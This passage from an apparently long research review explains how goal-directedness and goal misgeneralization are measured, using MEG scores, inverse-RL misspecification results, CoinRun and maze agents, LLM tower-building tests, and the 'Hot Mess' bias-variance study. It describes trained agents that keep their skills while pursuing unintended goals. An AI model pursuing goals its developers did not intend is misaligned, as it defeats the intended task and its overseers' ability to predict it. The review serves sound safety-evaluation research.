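Orseau and colleagues instead assume ε-greedy errors in their Bayesian account. The next table compares the two kinds of forecast for three agents that face the same choices as before, half on safe ground and half near a cliff where errors carry a penalty of 10. Scores are in nats per choice, over a record long enough that not knowing ε has a negligible effect.

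| Errors on safe ground | Errors near the cliff | Average loss | Soft-optimal forecast (MEG) | ε-greedy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 43% | 7% | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

MEG ranks the last agent highest because it loses the least utility, even though it merely guesses when on safe ground. The ε-greedy forecast ranks the agent with the fewest errors highest. MEG's ranking is more useful for judging accidents near cliffs, but errors on safe ground also matter when judging whether an agent can still find its way.

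A forecast could also allow both kinds of error by assuming that the agent is soft-optimal on most steps and acts at random on the rest. This would give the first agent its full 0.37 nats without lowering the others' scores. The extra parameter would lengthen the description slightly, which matters only for short records. However, the score would no longer depend on average utility alone, and the forecast would lose the worst-case guarantee that justifies using maximum entropy.

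### Inferring a goal from the wrong kind of error

An observer who assumes the wrong model of an agent's errors can also infer the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an algorithm that assumes one rule for how a reward function produces behaviour while the agent follows another. They ask when the algorithm will still find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, and when it will meet the stricter requirement of finding one that ranks all policies in the same order.

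| Rule the algorithm assumes | Same best policies if | Same ranking of policies if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is always optimal | The assumption is exactly right | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | The agent takes the best actions most often | Only the value of β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |

A Boltzmann-rational agent prefers better actions in the same way as a soft-optimal agent, but it values each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards. For a single decision, the two agents behave the same way. An ε-greedy agent takes the best actions most often, so an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality would still correctly infer the best policies.

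The best-fitting reward function could get the best actions right but rank other policies wrongly. For the agent that errs 10% of the time both on safe ground and near the cliff, the best-fitting function penalizes both errors equally. It therefore ranks a policy that errs in 15% of cliff choices and never on safe ground above one that errs in 20% of safe choices and never near the cliff. Under the true penalties, the first policy loses more than seven times as much. The search in CliffWorld may have found a utility function like this, with too small a penalty for the cliff, but MacDermott and colleagues don't describe the functions it found for the ε-greedy policies.

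MEG uses the maximum causal entropy rule. The only simple guarantee for that rule covers errors in the weight on entropy, which MEG already fits through β, so the guarantee doesn't protect against ε-greedy errors.

These results show only whether an inferred reward function is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the two functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate prove that under either of the two noisy rules, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward function at almost any distance from the true one.

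A mouse that goes to the cheese 51% of the time and one that goes 49% of the time behave almost identically, but the best explanation of the first is that it wants cheese and of the second that it avoids it. Both mice have a MEG of about 0.0002 nats, which is too low to support a conclusion about either one's goal. For a fixed utility function, a small change in the policy changes MEG only slightly, although the score is most sensitive near perfect play. A mouse that errs once in 100 trials scores 0.64 nats, compared with 0.69 for one that never errs.

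A slightly wrong assumption about γ, the discount on later rewards, can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate proved that however close two different discounts are, the distance between the reward functions they lead to can reach 0.5, at which point the functions are almost unrelated. In their earlier paper, they had supposed that nearly equal discounts would lead to similar reward functions. Cobbe and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with a discount, but MEG as MacDermott and colleagues define it adds up utility without one. Under MEG, a coin is therefore worth as much at step 500 as at step 50, so the predicted agent has no reason to hurry, and the forecast fits a fast agent badly.

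The same theorem covers wrong assumptions about what actions do, which matters for distribution shifts because a frozen network chooses its actions as if the training environment still existed. If a shift changes the effects of those actions and an observer infers a goal using the new effects, the observer is explaining the behaviour with the wrong environment. The agent with reversed controls, which seemed to have the goal of being on the left, is an extreme example, but the theorem shows that even after a tiny change there is no guarantee of inferring the right goal. Skalse and Abate also cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about which options an agent has is sometimes catastrophic. An observer might make that mistake with an agent that can no longer jump, by treating every failure to jump as a choice.

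These theorems all concern the worst case, and most of them allow any reward function as the answer. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the bad cases. For instance, a wrong discount does no harm if the reward function rewards only a single transition between states. A short list of candidate goals for CoinRun would offer similar protection, as long as it included the agent's real goal.

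### A mistake or a preference?

An observer might try to infer an agent's errors and goal together instead of assuming how it errs. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest combination of goal and planner can lead to a degenerate explanation.

The agent that errs 10% of the time everywhere shows that the difficulty arises even without a degenerate explanation. It may regard the cliff as ten times as bad as a stumble and slip at random, or it may regard the two as equally bad and be soft-optimal. Every action has the same probability under both hypotheses. The second is slightly simpler because it needs only one penalty instead of two, but an observer who accepted it would wrongly conclude that the agent considers a cliff no worse than a stumble.

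According to Skalse and Abate, some researchers have responded by adding known features of human error to the model by hand, and others by trying to learn the model of errors from data. Learning from data can avoid the problem only if the data contains something besides the behaviour to be explained, such as tasks where the person's goal is already known. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that the observer needs assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply.

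This information is easier to get about a trained network than about a person. A developer can use the same training method to produce agents with known goals, record how they err, and build the forecast from those errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't rule this out, because the developer knows those agents' goals without inferring them from the behaviour in question. The forecast could still fail after the shift, because an agent may make kinds of errors in the new environment that no agent made in training.

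### Blind spots

A trained agent may also fail in the same way every time it meets a certain situation. Suppose a CoinRun agent handles every obstacle correctly except one kind of monster, which it always walks into. The monster makes up one in ten obstacles, and the agent loses 10 units when it hits one and 1 unit for any other error. It therefore loses an average of 1 unit per obstacle, slightly more than the 0.95 it would lose by choosing at random between a right and a wrong action. Its signed MEG is therefore just below zero, although it handles 90% of obstacles perfectly.

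Scoring each kind of obstacle separately corrects this. The agent gets 0.69 nats per ordinary obstacle and −0.69 for the monster, so the observer can see that it has kept most of its skill but fails with the monster.

If the observer searches for an unknown goal, the same blind spot can raise the score. A utility function that rewards hitting this monster and clearing everything else predicts the agent perfectly, so the defect looks like part of the agent's goal. The observer can test for this by placing the monster away from the agent's route. An agent that wants to hit the monster should make a detour, while one that fails to avoid it should stay on its route.

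A related error is to expect an agent to use information it doesn't have. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese when the light is on and guesses between two directions when it is off, which is half the time. The mouse succeeds in 75% of trials, so an observer who ignores the light gives it a score of 0.13 nats per trial. If the observer's model accounts for the mouse being unable to locate the cheese in the dark, both directions have the same expected utility when the light is off, and the model predicts that the mouse will choose each one half the time. The score then rises to 0.35 nats per trial, the most that any mouse with this information could get.

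The general version of Orseau and colleagues' account also allows for this, because the agent can plan with an imperfect model of its environment and update that model as it learns. But an observer who attributes every failure to a false belief would never find a loss of competence. The observer needs separate evidence for the belief, such as a test showing that the network's output doesn't change when the monster appears.

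### Goals that depend on the context

Some agents may pursue different goals in different contexts. Suppose an agent always goes to the coin in levels with a dark background and always goes right in levels with a light one. The two backgrounds are equally common, and the coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent gets the coin in 75% of levels and ends up on the right in 75%, so it scores 0.13 nats per level for each goal. An agent that only wanted the coin but missed it in a quarter of levels would get the same score for the coin.

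A goal that depends on the background predicts this agent perfectly and scores 0.69. To consider such goals, the observer has to include the background among the target variables, just as the instructions have to be included for an agent that follows instructions. The longer goal also needs a penalty of 3.7 nats, made up of 2.3 to name one of ten possible features of the level and 1.4 to name a second goal from a list of four. It gains 0.56 nats per level over the simpler goal, so the gain outweighs the penalty after seven levels.

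Without the penalty, letting the goal depend on context would also raise the scores of incompetent agents. An agent that reacts to each background with an arbitrary fixed move would seem to have a different goal in each. As with the mouse that repeated a fixed series of turns, the penalty stops preventing this once the same backgrounds recur often. The observer then has to check whether the agent still reaches the supposed goal when a new obstacle makes its usual move ineffective.

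### Changes of goal

Averaging over a whole run can completely hide an agent's skill if its goal changes partway. Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices, aiming for the left in the first ten and the right in the last ten, and always chooses the side it is aiming for. It chooses each side ten times, as random play would on average, so its MEG is zero for wanting to be on either side. If the observer scores the two halves separately, each gets 6.9 nats. The change could have occurred in 19 places, with two possible orders of the goals, so describing it takes ln 38, or 3.6 nats. Subtracting this from the combined score leaves 10.2 nats of evidence that the agent is skilful.

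In the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, an apparent device was reclassified as an agent once the description allowed for changes of goal. But an agent that changes its goal too often still looks incompetent. At step 20, with four goals, each change adds about 4.4 nats to the description, and a purposeful step removes at most 1.39. The agent therefore has to follow its new goal for at least four steps before the change shortens the description overall. If it changes its goal every two or three steps, its record looks no better than random movement, even if every step is correct for its current goal.

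If the observer allows changes of goal, an agent that gets stuck can look as if it is skilfully pursuing two goals. Suppose a CoinRun agent runs normally for 100 steps and then keeps jumping in front of a crate for the other 900. If the list of goals includes staying at any one of 400 squares, the observer can describe this as a change from running right to staying by the crate. Specifying the change adds only about 10.6 nats, far less than the description saves over 900 steps. The observer can prevent this capability failure from being misread by allowing only goals that training could have rewarded, or by requiring the same kind of change to appear in other levels.

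### Thresholds and reference agents

Any test of retained competence needs a threshold, and MacDermott and colleagues don't propose one. Dividing an agent's score by an optimal policy's score corrects for the difficulty of the goal but not for the kind of errors the agent makes. If the observer required half of the optimal policy's score for the true reward in CliffWorld, all nine ε-greedy policies would fail, including the one that errs least. If the observer used the scores from the search instead, the policies with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 would pass, the second narrowly.

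The observer can get a better scale by scoring reference agents whose skill is already known. In the CliffWorld results, for example, if an agent scored 0.95 for the true reward, the observer could infer that it does as well as an optimal policy with ε = 0.3, and decide whether that is good enough. After a shift, the observer would train new agents on the alternative goal in the new environment, add errors at known rates, and score them the same way.

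The reference agents should cover several kinds of error. In the example with safe ground and a cliff, an agent that errs in 10% of its choices has the same MEG as one that errs in 25%, so a single series of ε-greedy reference agents would make the two look equally skilful. Adding agents with a deliberate blind spot and agents that change their goal at a known step would show how much blind spots and goal changes each lower the score.

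The observer also needs failing agents for comparison. Agents that repeat a single action or get stuck are as important to include as random ones, because they can score well for some goal. The fitted value of ε in the ε-greedy forecast can also show when an agent is close to chance. Orseau and colleagues report a best value of about 0.6 for their random walker. Under their definition, random play among four moves corresponds to an ε of 0.75 where one move is best and 0.5 where two are, so we would expect about 0.6 from an agent with no skill.

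The observer can calculate a threshold that random play will rarely pass. The agent mixture assigns a probability to every possible series of actions, and these probabilities add up to one. A random agent therefore has at most a 1% chance of producing a record that the mixture makes at least 100 times as probable as random action does, a difference of 4.6 nats in log probability. This holds for any number of goals in the mixture, provided that the observer fixes the goals and their weights in advance. It doesn't hold for a MEG whose goal and β the observer has fitted to the same record, so that score needs a separate set of runs. An agent stuck in front of a crate can also pass the threshold, because its behaviour is far from random.

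## What have measurements on trained networks and language models found?

Nobody seems to have published MEG scores for a trained neural network, before or after a distribution shift. Researchers have instead used simpler measurements. They have counted how often agents end up in particular places, compared agents' actions with the best possible ones, and looked inside networks for signs of what the networks track. The results show that trained systems can keep their skills while pursuing unintended goals, and that a single system can have several goals and fail for more than one reason.

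### Outcome counts for game-playing agents

The first demonstrations date from 2022, when Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared at a random spot during training. In levels with a randomly placed coin, getting the coin could conflict with heading for the end of the level. The researchers measured goal misgeneralization by counting runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin. Such runs became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and rarer still as that share increased.

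Even the agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training reached the end without getting the coin less often than the baseline policy, which can't see the coin. The coin may have attracted them slightly, or they may have died or got stuck more often than the baseline allows for. The count of these outcomes doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also isn't a goal-directedness score, because it doesn't measure how well "move right" predicts individual actions or how much better the agents do than random play.

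The maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of 102 mazes, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. With so few mazes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 94%. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a much larger follow-up, with 100 agents in nearly every scenario, 512 in one, and 1,000 test episodes per agent. Some of its tests used a black gem on a black background, which the agents couldn't see, so the experimenters could check how well an agent found a single yellow line and what it did in a maze that looked empty. Testing with a lone line is a useful control for competence, because an agent that can't reach it lacks some skill, whatever it prefers when it has a choice.

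An agent can also pursue the wrong goal badly. The agent that had learned to collect keys sometimes tried to pick up the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It then kept trying for the rest of the episode and left a chest unopened.

Langosco and colleagues found a different kind of split in their CoinRun agent, between the actor, which picks the actions, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's learning. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable end wall, the critic's estimate typically peaked just in front of the wall, but the actor carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there. If the actor had a 3% chance of stopping there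 each time, the chance of it never stopping would be about 3%.

This could be a problem for reading a utility function out of a network and computing MEG for it. The critic's values should predict the actor's behavior well in ordinary levels, where moving right and reaching the wall require the same actions, but badly in levels where the agent can move past the wall.

### A maze agent with more than one goal

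*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner, and in certain mazes to neither.

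The researchers collected 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using only three distances predicted the network's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes held back for testing. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, and from the decision square to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

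A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this would affect a goal-directedness score. If an observer treats each decision square as a choice between two directions, a single goal of reaching the cheese predicts the network's choices 0.09 nats per choice better than chance. A forecaster who always gives the statistical model's prediction a probability of 82.4% does 0.23 nats better than chance. So an observer who allows only one goal would see a rather incompetent cheese-seeker, while one who lets the goal depend on the maze would find the same behaviour much more predictable. The second observer has to describe three extra numbers, but the penalty for this is negligible over 5,000 mazes.

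Mini and colleagues then looked for the goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and in 11 of them high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those the network produced for a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese.

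These channels marked the cheese in different positions, so the network probably detects the cheese even when it runs past it. Trinh and colleagues suspected that their CoinRun agent, by contrast, doesn't represent the coin at all. Counting missed rewards alone wouldn't distinguish the two agents.

The researchers could steer the network only partially. For each square of a maze, they computed the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A network that took each step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a detour in 1.3% of runs, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top right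 corner. It may be less skilled at reaching those squares, or its tendency to head for the corner may be stronger there.

### Testing whether a model can do the task

When a language model fails at a task described to it, it may lack the ability or may not be fully using it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* distinguishes these cases by also testing the parts of a task on their own.

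The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Repeated measurements therefore matter. Given one block of 8 cm and another of 8.5 cm, a model that measures each of them once will correctly identify the taller one 67% of the time. If it measures each nine times and averages the results, it will be right 90% of the time. (This calculation and the next table are not from the paper.)

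The researchers first asked each model simply to find the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the whole task. For each set of blocks, a program added a randomly chosen error from the model's record to every height and picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations estimates how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as well as it did in the separate test. The goal-directedness score is

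GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 17.5 cm. The table below uses these numbers to compare two invented models. Scaled return is the measure from the earlier section on competence, and its upper end here is the best possible tower.

| Model | Could build | Builds | Scaled return | GD |
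|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures well on its own, carelessly in the full task | 17.2 cm | 16.6 cm | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Measures badly, but equally so in both | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.48 | 1 |

The careless model builds the taller tower, but the other one makes full use of its more limited ability.

A harder task was to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. Its parts were thinking of possible arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best. In another version, the model also had to build the towers. The program had a 20% chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply. A final version included all of this and also required the model to measure the blocks.

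The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

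GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the other models when they had to find the arrangement first, so their goal-directedness scores on that task were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level predicted from its separate tests. All eight models are now old, and the researchers left out models with built-in reasoning because these often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore more informative about the method than about current systems.

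If an agent does as well as before on the parts of a task after a distribution shift but worse on the whole, it has probably kept its skills, which is a reason to check whether it is pursuing another goal. This reasoning assumes that the agent understands how the parts fit together and tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. A low goal-directedness score also doesn't show what the agent is doing instead. The researchers suggest that training a model to give short or quick answers could conflict with careful building, but their test measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt.

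### Testing what a model knows about its surroundings

A capable agent that pursues the right goal will still make mistakes if it represents its environment incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues tested for this with the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square in a grid. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floors to mazes with a single route between any two squares. They generated ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each grid. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. It did so 100% of the time on open floors and 67% in the mazes.

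The last comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in skill. On an open floor, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so a random move is right about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in a maze. Even so, 67% accuracy in a maze is only 55% of the way from random to perfect play.

Besides accuracy, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's choices and those of an optimal policy that chooses equally among the best moves. The divergence compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two. It is zero when the two sets are identical and largest when they have no move in common. Unlike a log-probability score, it stays finite when the agent makes a move that the optimal policy never would. However, its value for an agent without skill isn't fixed. By the standard formula, an agent that picks randomly among four moves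 has a divergence of 0.38 nats if one move is best but only 0.22 if two are. That agent would look more competent on open floors than in mazes, whereas its MEG would be zero in both.

The divergence followed much the same pattern as the accuracy. When the model needed the key, it collected it, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the door was removed, the model was still drawn to the useless key, but it reached the goal 98.9% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model was skilfully pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

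To find out what the model's activations encoded about the grid, researchers trained small classifiers called probes on them. For each square, a probe predicted whether it contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A two-layer probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was less reliable about walls. After the model reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%.

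On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map that the probe had decoded. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

But some matches would occur by chance. If the decoded map always recommended just one of the three wrong moves, a random mistake would match it a third of the time. In the mazes, 37% of mistakes matched, barely more than chance. In grids with few walls, 88% matched, but there the map often recommends two moves, so chance matches are more common too. Over all grid sizes, the model's moves agreed with the real grid 87% of the time and with the decoded map 82.5% of the time.

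The researchers attribute this to using only the single most likely position for the agent and the goal. When they accepted moves that suited any of several likely positions, the model's moves agreed more often with the decoded map than with the real grid. Some of that increase is automatic, because more moves count as right. In a preliminary test, changing the activations affected the model's moves only when the researchers changed all layers at once. They have therefore shown that the activations contain a rough map, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves. The evidence that activations guide moves is stronger for the maze network, because changing a single number there could redirect it.

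Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more general concern that researchers who look inside networks still have to decide what counts as a goal. Their example is Xu and Rivera's classifier, which treats traces of sparse training as a sign of goal-directedness. The grid study partly avoids this problem because a probe for a square's position can be right or wrong.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach is to run the same model on the same task many times and see whether it always fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

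error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

The following examples, which are not from the paper, use the squared-error (Brier score) version of the formula. The right answer to a question is A, and the model gives one letter each time.

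| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 50% of the time, B 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If a model is right 80% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it errs, 80% of its error counts as variance. For a model that guesses at random, the share is only 50%. So a high variance share doesn't show that a model's mistakes differ from each other, because the model may be alternating between the right answer and one particular wrong answer.

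Hägele and colleagues asked the models how likely each answer was, so they mostly used a version for probabilities, but they report that the squared-error version gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions (GPQA and MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to topics such as its own survival.

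Their most robust finding is that variance makes up a larger share of the error when models reason for longer or take more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. The similar accuracy matters because accuracy affects the measure, as the table shows. But the questions themselves might still be responsible, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of a question's possible answers than a short one can.

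Averaging several attempts reduces the variance but not the bias. If variance is 80% of the error on one attempt, it is 11% of the remaining error after averaging 32 independent attempts. The researchers confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, but note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

Model size had less consistent effects. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, and the results were quite noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect failures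 on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

### Objections to the bias and variance measure

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that in most of the paper's experiments, larger models were as incoherent as smaller ones or less so. (Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the research.) Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that task length has a much clearer effect. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence inconsistent.

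RobertM also objects that the measure is a share, not an amount. A system that almost never makes mistakes could have a very high error-incoherence, and it isn't obvious why that should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein thinks it should, because if such a system pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, different copies would pursue different goals, and no copy would stick to its goal for long. He makes an exception for bad goals that the designers rewarded.

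The most important objection for goal misgeneralization is that bias can come from a lack of ability. RobertM points out that the small networks imitating an optimizer missed the target because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they were aiming elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that a broken model that always gives the same answer also has an error-incoherence of zero. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs past the coin and one that always gets stuck at the same crate would both have pure bias, so error-incoherence doesn't distinguish goal misgeneralization from that kind of capability failure.

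A commenter on RobertM's post argues that high error-incoherence counts against competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A capable system with a wrong goal should know the best way to reach it and so fail in the same way each time. If it picked a new goal at random on every run, it would have to keep track of its choice to get anywhere, and a system that lost track would look incompetent. Another commenter replies that random behaviour is often the best strategy, for example in games where an opponent could exploit a predictable player. A skilled player's results would then vary from game to game.

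The split between bias and variance also depends on what the observer counts as the same task. If the network that sometimes ran to the corner always makes the same choice in a given maze, its failures are all bias when the observer analyses each maze separately. But if the observer treats all the mazes as repeated attempts at one task with two outcomes, cheese or no cheese, the squared-error formula attributes 71% of the failures to variance, even though the network's choice is partly predictable from the position of the cheese.

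Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need a known right answer to measure bias, which limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals. For safety questions without fixed answer options, they measured only how much the answers varied. Unlike the coin experiments, their tasks weren't designed to separate the intended goal from another goal that training would have rewarded equally. Their results therefore don't show how often a shift that separates two such goals produces consistent errors.
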